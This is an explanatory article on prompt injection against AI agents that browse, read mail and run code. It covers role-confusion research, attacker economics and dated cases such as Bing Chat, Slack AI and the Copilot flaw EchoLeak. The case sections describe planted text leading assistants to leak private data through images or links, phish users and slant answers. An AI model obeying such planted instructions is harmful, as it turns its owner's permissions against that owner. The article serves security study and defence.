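# How attackers adapt to AI agents that browse, run code and use tools

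## What changes when a language model can act

A large language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text. Most people first used these models in 2022 and 2023 as chatbots, which answered in words and left readers to act on the answers. Developers have since connected models to tools, which are functions a model can call, such as a browser, a command line, a mailbox or a payment service. An AI agent is a model that has tools and takes several steps toward a goal with limited human supervision. People now let agents sort their mail and fix their code, and some agents keep working between conversations, when no user is present.

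An agent reads text that strangers wrote and acts with its owner's permissions. If a stranger's text can steer the agent, the stranger can use those permissions. Security researchers have shown many times that this works. It is harder to establish whether criminals have done the same, and how long they took after each new tool came out. That requires knowing why the steering works and when the public got each tool.

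### One sequence of tokens

When a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, the model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a page written by somebody else. The software joins these into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Every token then passes through the same attention mechanism, which relates each token to the others. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) points out that this mechanism has no built-in distinction between instructions and data.

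Older software can keep commands separate from data. A program that looks up a customer in a database can use a parameterised query, which sends the command and the customer's name separately, so the database engine never runs the name as a command, whatever it contains. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that a language model has no basis for such a separation because it only ever predicts the "next token". He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete cure.

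Developers wrap each stretch of text in role tags that mark it as coming from the developer, the user or a tool. They also train models to give the developer's instructions priority over the user's and to treat tool output as information only. But the tags reach the model in the same stream as the text they label, and only the model's training leads it to respect them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore classes delimiters and role labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

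Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how far role tags fall short of controlling which role a model assigns to text. They built probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, and trained them on identical web text wrapped in different role tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. When they ran a probe over a conversation, the tags made almost no difference. Passages in the style of the model's private reasoning registered as reasoning at 85 per cent with the correct tags, 83 per cent with no tags, and 85 per cent when the researchers labelled the entire conversation as the user's words. The most revealing case for agents is text that sounds like a user but carries the tool label. In three of the models, the probes still put the chance that such text came from the user at 79 to 88 per cent.

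That conversation was a single exchange about gardening on one open model. A larger test provides stronger evidence. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the attacker's success rate rose from 2 per cent where the probes measured the least confusion about roles to 70 per cent where they measured the most. The probes measured this confusion before the model had generated any text.

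*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) goes further and argues that models of the present design cannot keep instructions and data apart. Part of its evidence comes from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and measures the distance between the model's internal representations of instruction text and user text. On a scale where zero means the two distributions are identical, the distance was about 0.61 at the input, rose to about 0.91 by the eighth layer, and then shrank through to the final layers, where the model settles its output. The model therefore separates the two to some degree, but the separation fades before the output. This is suggestive, but the test covered only one compressed model and 300 text samples of each kind, and fading under today's training does not show that no training could sustain the separation. The LLMON researchers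 are trying to train models to maintain it by explicitly labelling every block of instruction and data.

Models don't obey every hostile instruction they read. When Ye and colleagues hid a plain, familiar kind of command in a web page, it succeeded in at most 2% of tries on all but one of their models. But models still don't resist hostile instructions reliably. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, was still calling prompt injection an "unresolved problem".

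### How the weakness got its name

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which OpenAI's GPT-3 was told to translate a sentence but instead followed an instruction inside it. The next day, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name prompt injection, after SQL injection, an attack on databases in which a visitor types a command where the program expects a name. He hoped prompt injection could be fixed the same way as SQL injection, by giving the model its instructions and data separately. OpenAI already had a model with separate fields for the two, but it was just as easy to mislead through the data field. By April 2023, Willison had added a note that this fix looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on existing model designs.

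Others had found the attack before him. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* reproduces a private warning that the security firm sent to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. Ten days later a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, used the phrase "prompt injection" in public, and Willison (2025) credits that user with coining it. The public began to misuse the technique almost immediately after the September post. On 15 September a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that ran on GPT-3 and replied to anyone who mentioned remote work. Within days, Twitter users had made it disclose its own instructions and issue mock threats against the president, though nobody seems to have profited.

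Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. The bot's case was direct prompt injection, because the attacker was the person talking to the system. In indirect prompt injection, which Kai Greshake and colleagues described in 2023, the user is the victim, and the attacker plants the text in something the system will read on the user's behalf, such as a web page, an email or a code repository. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV for the recruiter's software to find. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) add in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that a single poisoned page can reach every user whose assistant retrieves it, with no further effort from the attacker.

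A jailbreak, unlike a prompt injection, is a prompt that gets a model to do what its training taught it to refuse. Willison (2024) complained that people kept confusing the two. By his test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes, there is no prompt injection unless an application has joined trusted and untrusted text. The two can occur together, and Brodt and colleagues make them the first and second stages of a seven-stage model of an attack. But an injection often needs no jailbreak. Forwarding an email is an innocent act that any mail assistant will perform, so training a model to refuse harmful requests does little against an injected request to forward the wrong one. An agent's use of a permitted tool for an attacker's purpose is called tool misuse.

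Sources don't agree on what "prompt injection" covers. *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, from Pillar Security (which sells security products), notes that OWASP and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, both classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. A published count of "prompt injections" may therefore include many cases of users getting a chatbot to swear.

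### One sentence and three systems

Suppose a web page contains one sentence instructing any machine that reads it to serve the page's author. Three systems read the page, and all are equally likely to comply.

The first is a chatbot that can only summarise. At worst it gives its user a false summary. This can do harm if the user believes it, but the user still has to act on it, for example by buying the wrong thing or trusting the wrong person. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), which announced the company's first tools, likewise observed that language models on their own can only "emit text", which some other process has to act on.

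The second system can also open links and read the user's mail, so the sentence can lead it to find a private message and send the contents in a request to a server the attacker controls. This is exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of private data to an outside party. The user may see only an ordinary summary.

The third can also run commands on the user's computer. A stranger who has written one sentence on a web page may then obtain remote code execution, the ability to run commands on someone else's machine. The stranger could delete files, copy passwords or install software that stays after the conversation ends. David C's rule is to estimate the damage by asking what would happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools.

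All three systems received the same sentence, and the model was equally likely to obey it in each. A test that measures only how often a model complies would give them the same score, even though they differ in what matters most to an attacker, which is what each system can do once the model complies.

### The confused deputy and the three conditions

Security engineers called this kind of failure the confused deputy problem before language models existed. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority to do something they aren't authorized to do themselves. For example, a print service might have permission to open any file on a shared computer. If a clerk who isn't allowed to open the payroll file asks the service to print it, the service checks only its own permissions and prints the file. The usual fix is to make the service check the clerk's permissions instead.

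That repair requires the deputy to know who is asking. An agent often cannot tell, for the reasons above, so David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He passes on a simple rule from an exchange between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant that opened a stranger's email would lose every tool the stranger had no right to use. The rule is good, but it would make a mail assistant less useful, since much of what people want from one is to act on email from others.

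*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three conditions that together expose an agent to data theft: it has access to private data, it reads untrusted content, and it can send information out. An agent that meets only two of them is comparatively safe. If it meets all three, an attacker who controls the content can get the agent to send them the data. The conditions are easier to meet than they sound. An agent with access to a mailbox meets the first two, because the mailbox holds private messages and anyone can write to it, and it meets the third if it can also send email. An agent can also leak data by loading an image, fetching a web address or showing the user a link to click, so even the summarising chatbot is harmless only as long as it holds nothing private and its output stays plain text.

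The three conditions cover only data theft. An agent that can delete files or spend money can do serious damage without sending private data to anyone.

OpenAI knew much of this before it released its first tools in March 2023. Its red-teamers, people asked to attack the company's own product, had found ways to use plugins for prompt injection and for sending fraudulent email. In response, OpenAI let its browser retrieve pages but not submit forms, and gave its code interpreter, which ran programs for the user, no internet connection. A request for a page can still carry data out, and OpenAI conceded that the browser restriction reduced the risk without removing it. Such limits loosened over the next three years. In June 2025, for example, OpenAI's coding agent Codex gained internet access, off by default (Willison, 2025).

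### When each capability reached the public

The fullest public log of such steps is OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), and its *ChatGPT Business* (2026) covers business customers. The log follows only OpenAI, and other companies sometimes took a step earlier. Microsoft's search assistant Bing Chat, for example, was public by February 2023. Some of the other dates below come from Willison, an outside observer. Willison (2024) described Anthropic's demonstration of computer use, in which a model operates a desktop, as new. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, dates two OpenAI products that browse for the user, and Willison (2026) dates ChatGPT Work, which can use connected apps and a browser.

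| Date | Release | What it added | Dated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March 2023 | ChatGPT plugins, browser and code interpreter, for a waiting list | Fetching web pages, running code, calling outside services | OpenAI |
| 12 May 2023 | Browsing and plugins, for Plus subscribers | The same tools for paying users | OpenAI |
| 6 July 2023 | Code interpreter, for Plus subscribers | Running code on uploaded files | OpenAI |
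| 27 September 2023 | Browsing restored | Web access, absent since 3 July | OpenAI |
| 10 January 2024 | GPT Store | Custom versions of ChatGPT made by other people | OpenAI |
| 13 February 2024 | Memory, in a small test; Plus subscribers on 29 April | Information carried from one conversation to the next | OpenAI |
| 2024 | Anthropic's computer use | Operating a desktop | Willison |
| November 2024 | Model Context Protocol (MCP), from Anthropic | An open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data | Month only |
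| 14 January 2025 | Scheduled tasks | Acting at a set time | OpenAI |
| 4 June 2025 | Connectors for research tasks, including Gmail, GitHub and custom MCP links | Reading private mail, files and code | OpenAI |
| June 2025 | Internet access for Codex | A coding agent with a way out | Willison |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Automated use of a browser | Willison |
| 12 August 2025 | Gmail in ordinary chat, for Pro subscribers; Plus a day later | Mail consulted without a fresh request | OpenAI |
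| 27 August 2025 | Codex in the terminal, code editors and GitHub | A coding agent in the developer's own workspace | OpenAI |
| 29 September 2025 | Instant Checkout | Buying goods, once the user confirms | OpenAI |
| October 2025 | ChatGPT Atlas | A browser with ChatGPT built in | Willison |
| 18 December 2025 | App directory | A public catalogue of third-party apps | OpenAI |
| 18 June 2026 | Record & Replay in Codex | Turning a recorded workflow into a skill | OpenAI |
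| 9 July 2026 | ChatGPT Work | Connected apps and a browser in one product | Willison |
| 29 September 2026 | "Dots", and automations that events in other apps can start | Work that continues between conversations | OpenAI |

A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads to perform a kind of task. Skills were in use by June 2026, but the entry for that month doesn't show when they began. Registries, the public catalogues from which users install other people's add-ons, date back in other forms to the Plugin Store, which opened with the beta of May 2023.

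Many capabilities also reached a limited group of users before their wider release. Plugins took seven weeks to go from a waiting list to release to subscribers, and the gap was fifteen weeks for the code interpreter and eleven for memory. A researcher needs only one account and can start at the first release, but criminals need victims, so it is fairer to measure their response time from the second. Withdrawals also affect the timing. Nobody could have attacked ChatGPT's own browsing tool in August 2023, for example, because OpenAI had switched it off in July for displaying content in ways the company did not want.

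The user's role shrank as the number of tools grew. In June 2025, someone who wanted ChatGPT to search their Gmail had to select the connector for each research task. From August, ChatGPT could check the mailbox whenever it seemed relevant. Since September 2026, a change in a connected app, such as a new message in a channel the user has asked ChatGPT to monitor, can start an automation, and an outsider may have written that message.

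## Why attackers would be expected to follow new capabilities

An outsider whose message can trigger someone else's automation has a kind of access, but that access doesn't make money by itself. People who attack computers for a living have to earn more than they spend, so we can roughly predict which capabilities they will follow and how soon.

### When an attack pays

Suppose that N agents meet a piece of hostile content and that the attack succeeds on a share s of them. Each success brings the attacker v on average, and the whole effort costs c. The attack pays when

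N × s × v > c

This reasoning is older than AI agents. Roitzsch's slides *Plight of the Targeted Attacker* (2010), on a paper by Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, set out the same terms: the number of people attacked, times the share who fall for it, times the average value of each victim, minus the cost. In a later paper, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley insists that the cost include finding victims and turning access into money, and that the gain be averaged over all attempts, including failures. He also rejects the common assumption that online attacks cost next to nothing. If they did, he argues, spam would overwhelm all other traffic.

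In an invented example, 10,000 agents visit a hostile page and the attack succeeds on 1 per cent of them, or 100 agents. The attack costs $1,000. If each success is worth $5, the attacker takes in $500 and loses money. If each is worth $50, the same page brings in $5,000, for a profit of $4,000.

| Invented case | N | s | v | c | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 1% | $5 | $1,000 | −$500 |
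| Each success worth more | 10,000 | 1% | $50 | $1,000 | +$4,000 |
| More agents reached | 100,000 | 1% | $5 | $1,000 | +$4,000 |
| Success more likely | 10,000 | 10% | $5 | $1,000 | +$4,000 |
| Attack cheaper to run | 10,000 | 1% | $5 | $100 | +$400 |

A tenfold rise in N, s or v has the same effect on profit. A defence that cuts the success rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent therefore leaves the attacker no worse off if ten times as many agents encounter the attack. A tenfold cut in cost also turns the loss into a profit, but the profit is small, so this suits an attacker who can run many attacks.

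With the starting figures, the attack loses money whenever v is below $10. As v rose from $1 to $9, an observer would see almost no criminal activity and might conclude that criminals had no interest in agents. Real attackers differ in skill and costs, so attacks would increase less abruptly, but a long period with few attacks is still weak evidence that they will stay rare.

This reasoning doesn't cover attackers with motives other than profit, whom Herley leaves out of his analysis. A researcher who wants to publish an attack needs only one success. A spy who wants one official's mail may spend far more on it than any criminal buyer would pay. The formula explains these attackers' behaviour only if v includes things like reputation and intelligence, which are hard to price.

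### Which term each capability changes

Browsing and mail connectors let attackers reach more targets, since each gives outsiders another place to leave text that an agent will read. The number of targets rose again when ChatGPT began to check connected mailboxes without being asked. Public registries of add-ons also increase it, because one hostile add-on can reach everyone who installs it.

Access to private mail, source code, a command line or a checkout mainly raises v. The three systems in the previous section had the same s but very different v. Memory may also raise v, because an attacker whose instructions survive the session can profit more than once from a single success.

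The effect on s is harder to predict because an attack succeeds only if the model obeys the hostile text and is competent enough to finish the job. Training against prompt injection makes obedience less likely, while general progress makes an obedient agent more likely to complete a task of several steps. The user can also intervene. Instant Checkout, for example, raised v, but its confirmation step should lower s. Automations that run while the user is away give the user no chance to intervene unless they stop to ask permission.

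A shared standard such as MCP can lower c, because an attacker may be able to reuse the same work against several products.

Google applied similar reasoning to hostile instructions on web pages in *AI threats in the wild*, an April 2026 post about a scan that had found mostly pranks and experiments. It explained this by saying that attackers weigh costs against benefits. Indirect prompt injection had seemed exotic and difficult, and hijacked systems often failed to carry out the malicious action reliably. In the formula's terms, c was high and s was low. Google expected attempts to become more common and more sophisticated, because more capable systems are more valuable targets and attackers have started to automate their own work with agents. This is a forecast from a company that sells AI models and security services, and it assumes that greater capability helps attackers. A more capable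 model might also be better at recognising a hostile instruction, in which case s would fall as v rose.

### Three precedents

New features in older software have also let a stranger's data act as commands. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) puts prompt injection in the same class as SQL injection for this reason. The dates of these precedents are known, so they give some idea of how long criminals take to exploit a new feature.

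**Word macros.** A macro is a small program stored in a document to automate a task. According to Muttik (1999), in *Throwback Thursday*, the researcher Joel McNamara wrote a macro virus as a demonstration in December 1994, and the first one in the wild, Concept, appeared the following summer. NCSA (1997), a survey by the US National Computer Security Association, dates Concept to July, about seven months after the demonstration. By early 1997 Concept had infected 49 per cent of the 300 large North American sites in the survey, and macro viruses made up 80 per cent of reported infections. Antivirus companies were among the sponsors, and respondents' estimates could be off by as much as half, according to the survey, but macro viruses would still be very common even with an error that large. Muttik counted about 5,000 macro viruses by September 1999.

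There was no obvious money in this apparently fast pursuit of a new capability, so the seven months are a poor guide to how quickly people move when they need to make a profit. The Christian Science Monitor's *New Kind of Virus Riles Fanfare for Windows 95* (September 1995) called Concept "not very destructive" and reported that Microsoft had unwittingly shipped it to hardware makers on CD-ROM. *20 Years of Macro Malware* (2015), from the antivirus vendor Trend Micro, describes a virus that did little more than display a dialogue box.

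Muttik notes that an older program, the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3, never had a virus problem, although it had macros too and people had long known that someone could write a virus in them. Its macro language was simple and could reach files only through the menus, so the user would have seen the infection happen on screen. Attackers abused macros far more in later programs, where they were more powerful and worked out of sight. Agents have also become more powerful and harder for users to watch.

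**SQL injection.** Jeff Forristal, interviewed in *How Was SQL Injection Discovered?* (Kerner, 2013), published the first public discussion of the attack in December 1998. How long criminals took to use it depends on which attacks are counted. The FTC (2003), the US consumer protection agency, wrote in a complaint against the clothing company Guess that the industry began to receive reports of successful attacks on web applications in 2000, a category that includes SQL injection and other attacks. In February 2002 a visitor used SQL injection to read card numbers from Guess's site. But Netcraft's *US Regulators Probe Security Lapses at Retailers* credits a programmer, Jeremiah Jacks, with finding the hole, so that case counts as a demonstration rather than criminal use.

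Large-scale theft came much later. A Justice Department indictment dates the SQL injection attack on Heartland Payment Systems, a card processor, to about 26 December 2007, nine years after Forristal's article. The thieves took more than 130 million card numbers. Mass use followed within two years. eWeek's *An Unpleasant Anniversary* (2009) reported that IBM's security researchers saw 5,000 SQL injection events a day in May 2008 and 600,000 a day in the summer of 2009. These events are attempts that may well have failed, and IBM sells security services, but marketing is unlikely to explain a 120-fold rise.

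The weakness was old by then, but Tom Cross of IBM told eWeek that criminals had only recently worked out how to use it broadly to steal money. They had automated tools that attacked any vulnerable site they could find, which lowered c. They also used the hijacked sites to send visitors to other software that attacked their computers, so even an obscure site had some value. The formula fits this history fairly well, though in 1998 it would have been little help in predicting the year criminals would start doing this.

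By the 2020s, profit-seeking criminals were using Office macros to install malware. Microsoft announced in October 2021 and February 2022 that it would block two kinds of macro by default, and the changes reached users during 2022. *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022), by the email security vendor Proofpoint, reported that use of macro-enabled attachments fell by about 66 per cent between October 2021 and June 2022. Over the same period, the number of campaigns using Windows shortcut files or container files, such as disk images and archives, rose by nearly 175 per cent. At least ten of the groups Proofpoint tracks had begun using shortcut files since February 2022.

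The counts behind these percentages are small. Computer Weekly gives just under 70 campaigns with one of the two kinds of macro in October 2021 and about 21 the following June, and a single busy group could push the monthly figures up. But the change lasted, and almost six months into 2023, macros had barely appeared in the campaigns Proofpoint observed (Computer Weekly, 2023). In a follow-up report, Proofpoint described the change spreading as one group adopted a technique and others began using it within weeks or months.

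Criminals took about nine years to exploit SQL injection on a large scale, but less than one to give up most of their macros. In 2022 Microsoft was blocking the macros they depended on, so they had to find another method or lose their income. They had no comparable pressure to adopt SQL injection in 1998. This suggests that the date a new capability appears may matter less to criminals than whether their existing methods still work.

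### Why many workable attacks go unused

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) try to explain why most internet users are unharmed each year, although many take poor precautions. They argue that someone who attacks in bulk needs a profit on average, and a method that works on a particular victim may lose money across a million. For example, knowing the name of a customer's dog might open the occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts are worth.

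Herley's later paper separates attacks that scale, in which doubling the number of victims adds little to the cost, from those that need work on each victim. Roitzsch's slides illustrate the difference with a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,800. At the minimum wage, $2,800 would pay for an hour's work on each of 386 victims. To match the campaign's revenue, an attacker working this way would have to make about 900,000 times as much from each victim, on average, as the campaign made from each recipient.

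An attacker who works on victims one at a time must also find the ones worth attacking. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and one attempt in 20 must pay off, Herley calculates, the attacker needs a visible sign that is 500 times more common among good targets than among everyone else, and such signs are rare.

Part of this argument does not apply to prompt injection. A hostile web page costs the same to put up however many agents read it, so in Herley's terms it scales. But N includes only agents that have the right tools and permissions. If one visit in 1,000 came from such an agent (another invented figure), the page in the worked example would need ten million visits to reach its 10,000 agents. Herley also points out that attacks which reach millions of people are hard to hide. The developer of a hosted agent can change it for every user at once, as OpenAI did when it switched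 off browsing in July 2023, so the attacker may have only a short time to recover the cost.

Attackers also have to turn access into money. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need "mules", people who receive the stolen money and pass it on in a form the bank cannot recall. Herley argues that the supply of mules limits this business far more than the supply of passwords does. He also cites a market price of $100 to $180 per thousand hijacked computers in developed countries. Full control of an ordinary person's machine was therefore worth 10 to 18 cents, far less than the $5 in the worked example. The prices are old, and a programmer's computer with the keys to a company's systems should be worth far more. Still, security researchers can rate remote code execution as severe even when it is worth little to a criminal.

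Because attackers have limited time, a new attack has to earn more than their existing method, not just make a profit. If a month of attacking agents would earn $4,000 and a month of ordinary phishing $6,000 (both figures invented), the attacker should keep phishing, even though attacking agents satisfies N × s × v > c. This is the strongest reason to expect a long delay, and it holds even if agents are insecure.

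### What cheaper attacks would change

The usual reply is that AI lowers c. *Failure got cheap*, a personal blog post by Vauda, summarises a May 2025 paper by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that uses nearly the same formula: profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a weakness and building the attack. If language models cut that cost sharply, attacking thousands of little-used programs that nobody bothered with before becomes worthwhile. Finding the dog's name could become worthwhile too, since a model could search a million social media profiles, a task a person would find too tedious. If a model did the hour of research in Roitzsch's example for seven cents, an invented price, the $2,800 would cover 40,000 people instead of 386.

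SQL injection supports this reply, because its mass use came with automated tools. But automation helps less with recruiting mules, the part of the work that Herley thinks matters most, than with writing convincing messages. And if AI halves the cost of both attacking agents and phishing people, attackers may have no reason to switch, and the result could be more phishing. Falling costs are a good reason to expect more attacks in total, but a weaker reason to expect attacks on agents in particular, unless something about agents also raises N, s or v.

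### Predictions

The argument yields four predictions that later evidence could contradict.

1. Researchers will demonstrate attacks soon after a release, within weeks or a few months. They don't have to make a profit, and being early improves their reputation. A powerful new tool that went a year without a published attack would count against this.

2. Criminal use will come later, and isolated cases will come well before mass use. The precedents don't supply a number: SQL injection allows anything from about two years to more than nine, depending on which event one counts. The first known case also sets only an upper limit on the delay, since victims may not notice a theft or may keep it quiet. If criminals regularly used a technique before any researcher had described it, the prediction would be wrong.

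3. As agents gain access to mail, code and payments, attackers will aim less at altering a model's answers and more at theft and control. They should go first for agents whose owners hold something easy to sell. Altered answers won't disappear, because a false recommendation that brings a shop more customers pays without any stolen goods to dispose of.

4. Old methods will survive wherever they still work. SQL injection has had an effective fix for many years, yet CISA's *Secure by Design Alert*, which the US cybersecurity agency issued with the FBI in March 2024, still called it prevalent. The alert followed a campaign that hit thousands of organisations through one file transfer program, which SecurityWeek's *US Government Urges Software Makers to Eliminate SQL Injection Vulnerabilities* identifies as MOVEit. Prompt injection has no such fix, so its simplest forms should last at least as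 long against agents that remain vulnerable to them. Where a defence does close off a profitable method, the macro block suggests that criminals will change course within months. A mass move from phishing to attacks on agents while phishing still paid as well as before would be evidence against this prediction.

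## Researchers' demonstrations against assistants that browse and read mail

The first prediction, that researchers would publish attacks soon after a release, is the easiest to check because researchers date their work. Most of them practice coordinated disclosure, which means they report a flaw privately, give the developer time to fix it and then publish. The date of the private report is therefore a better measure of how fast researchers work than the publication date, which also depends on the developer.

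### Bing Chat and the first leaks

According to ProCheckUp's *Prompt Injection against AI language models* (2023), Microsoft announced Bing Chat on 8 February 2023. It answered questions using web search, and in Microsoft's Edge browser it could also read the page on the user's screen with permission. That same month, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described in *Not what you've signed up for* how a page could take over the conversation. Willison (2023) wrote about their public demonstration on 1 March.

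Before there was a product to attack, the researchers built a mock assistant with search, mail, an address book and a memory, all of which returned only prepared content. When Bing Chat appeared, they tried the same attacks on it, planting instructions in pages on their own computers so that the public wouldn't encounter them.

Some of the planted text only changed Bing Chat's answers, making it summarise search results falsely or slant its replies to suit a conservative or liberal reader. Other pages used the assistant to get information from the user. In one test, a researcher playing a journalist asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, asked about the user's plans, job and pen name, and then offered a link personalised with the name it had learned. The planted text had set the goal and told the assistant to avoid suspicion, but the model generated the small talk itself.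 Another page had Bing Chat tell the user that they had won a gift card and needed to verify an account to claim it.

These are selected conversations, reported without success rates, so they don't show how often the attack worked. Microsoft's defences had a gap, because Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak but followed similar instructions from a web page. The most alarming result, in which the assistant forwarded a hostile email to everyone in the address book, occurred only in the mock-up.

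In the journalist test, the user still had to give a name and follow a link. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, demonstrated an attack that required neither. His post *Bing Chat*, on his site Embrace The Red, describes how text on a page, such as a reader's comment or an advertisement, could make Bing Chat send an outsider a summary of the page and the conversation, along with any passwords on the page. The data was sent when the user's browser loaded an image, so the user didn't have to click anything. Rehberger reported the problem to Microsoft on 8 April 2023 and heard on 15 June, 68 days later, that the company had a fix. He concluded from his own tests that Bing Chat now loaded images only from a short list of Microsoft addresses.

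OpenAI received a report of the same kind of leak in ChatGPT on 9 April 2023 and answered "won't fix", according to Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)*. Rehberger thanked Anthropic, Microsoft and the automation company Zapier for fixing the flaws he had reported to them.

Plugins allowed a web page to affect more than the user's conversation with ChatGPT. In May 2023, the month paying subscribers got plugins, Rehberger showed that a web page could make ChatGPT fetch the user's latest email through one plugin and send out a summary of it through another. Willison wrote in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen* that it was the first working demonstration of its kind he had seen. Rehberger published a screenshot but not the malicious instructions.

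Google's assistant, Bard, gained access to users' personal documents that autumn. Willison reported in *Hacking Google Bard* that by November researchers had used a shared Google document to make Bard leak earlier parts of a conversation. Google already allowed images only from its own addresses, roughly the same fix Microsoft had chosen in June, but the researchers found a Google service at an approved address that would accept the data. Google said it had fixed the problem, but a list of trusted addresses protects data only if every service on it is safe, and the same weakness came up again in 2025.

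### Assistants inside the workplace

A company's own assistant can leak more than a search assistant because it searches private messages and files. Slack AI, on sale since February 2024, answers questions from a company's Slack conversations. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes a developer who stores a software key in a private channel and later asks Slack AI for it. The assistant also searches public channels the developer has never joined, and an attacker has left a message in one of them. That message causes the assistant to include a link in its answer that sends the key to the attacker if the developer clicks it. In the published example, the answer cited only the developer's own private message as its source, which would make the theft hard to trace.

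The attacker needed an account in the same Slack workspace, so the danger came mainly from insiders and people who had already broken in. But on 14 August 2024, the day PromptArmor reported the flaw, Slack AI also began to read uploaded files. PromptArmor, which sells security monitoring, argued that an outsider could now carry out the same attack with a PDF. It had finished its tests before the change and never tried this.

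Slack replied on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient, because the information in PromptArmor's first video came from a public channel, which any member can search. PromptArmor published anyway so that customers could change their settings. Slack's owner, Salesforce, then told Candid.Technology that it had deployed a patch and had no evidence "at this time" of unauthorised access to customer data.

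Microsoft 365 Copilot, which companies could buy from November 2023, reads an employee's mail, files, calendar and chats. Rehberger sent Microsoft a first report about it on 17 January 2024, and Microsoft closed it the next day as low severity. In February he sent a complete demonstration, which Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes. An email or a shared document made Copilot search for other messages without asking the user and put what it found, such as sales figures or login codes, in a link that leaked the data if the user clicked it. Unlike the Bing Chat attack, which leaked material already on the page or in the conversation, this one made Copilot retrieve secrets from elsewhere.

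By early July Rehberger's attack no longer worked, and he made it public on 24 August, more than six months after the full report. Microsoft didn't tell him how it had fixed the flaw. He noticed only that Copilot seemed to have stopped displaying links.

That same August, Zenity Labs, part of a company that sells security for AI agents, published an attack on Microsoft's Copilot. An outsider could take control of a victim's Copilot by sending one email, Teams message or calendar invitation, even if the victim never opened the message or invitation. The attacker could then search the victim's data and choose every word of Copilot's replies. Zenity said that, as of 11 August, Microsoft's existing security products neither blocked nor detected the attack. Zenity was still working with Microsoft on a remedy when it published.

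### EchoLeak

In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of a company that sold protection for AI systems, found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker steal data by sending a single email. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak. The attack was zero-click, meaning the victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The victim only had to keep using Copilot as usual.

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, traces the flaw to how Copilot collects material. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the mailbox, stored files, internal sites and chat history for anything relevant and gives it all to the model together. A stranger's email can therefore end up beside a confidential file. In this form of the confused deputy problem, which Ravia calls an "LLM scope violation", untrusted text leads the model to use trusted data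 without the user's consent.

Microsoft had foreseen part of this and installed several safeguards, but each had a gap. A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection but missed Aim's email, which Ravia blames on a shortage of realistic examples for training such classifiers. A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers missed some link formats. The browser would load images only from approved addresses, but a Microsoft service on that list would fetch material from elsewhere, much as in the Bard case. Copilot couldn't send email by itself, but it could leak data just by displaying an answer.

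The attack could leak anything in Copilot's context, including the whole chat history and any files it had just retrieved. It worked only if the employee asked something that led Copilot to retrieve the hostile email. Aim wrote its email to match many likely questions and said this was enough for its demonstration, but it gave no success rate.

EchoLeak received two severity scores out of 10. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry by the Spanish cybersecurity agency INCIBE, gives 9.3 (critical). Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces a score of 7.5 (high) from the US government's vulnerability database. Both scores rate the attack as easy to carry out remotely, and neither measures whether anyone used it. The lower score reflects a serious loss of confidentiality and no other damage, all within the flawed component. The higher score also counts harm beyond that component. The difference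 depends largely on whether an employee's mail and files count as part of Copilot or as separate things that Copilot exposed, which is unclear in a scoring system designed for ordinary software.

In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) date the first repairs to April 2025 and the full repair to May. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and the details became public on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips certain links and images from external mail. Microsoft also reportedly gave customers an option to keep external mail away from Copilot in some situations. This option addresses the cause more directly than a better filter would, but Copilot may then miss a client's message that the employee needed. Reddy and Gujral also recommend tracking where each piece of text came from and limiting what it can reach accordingly, which is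 close to the rule that David C passed on.

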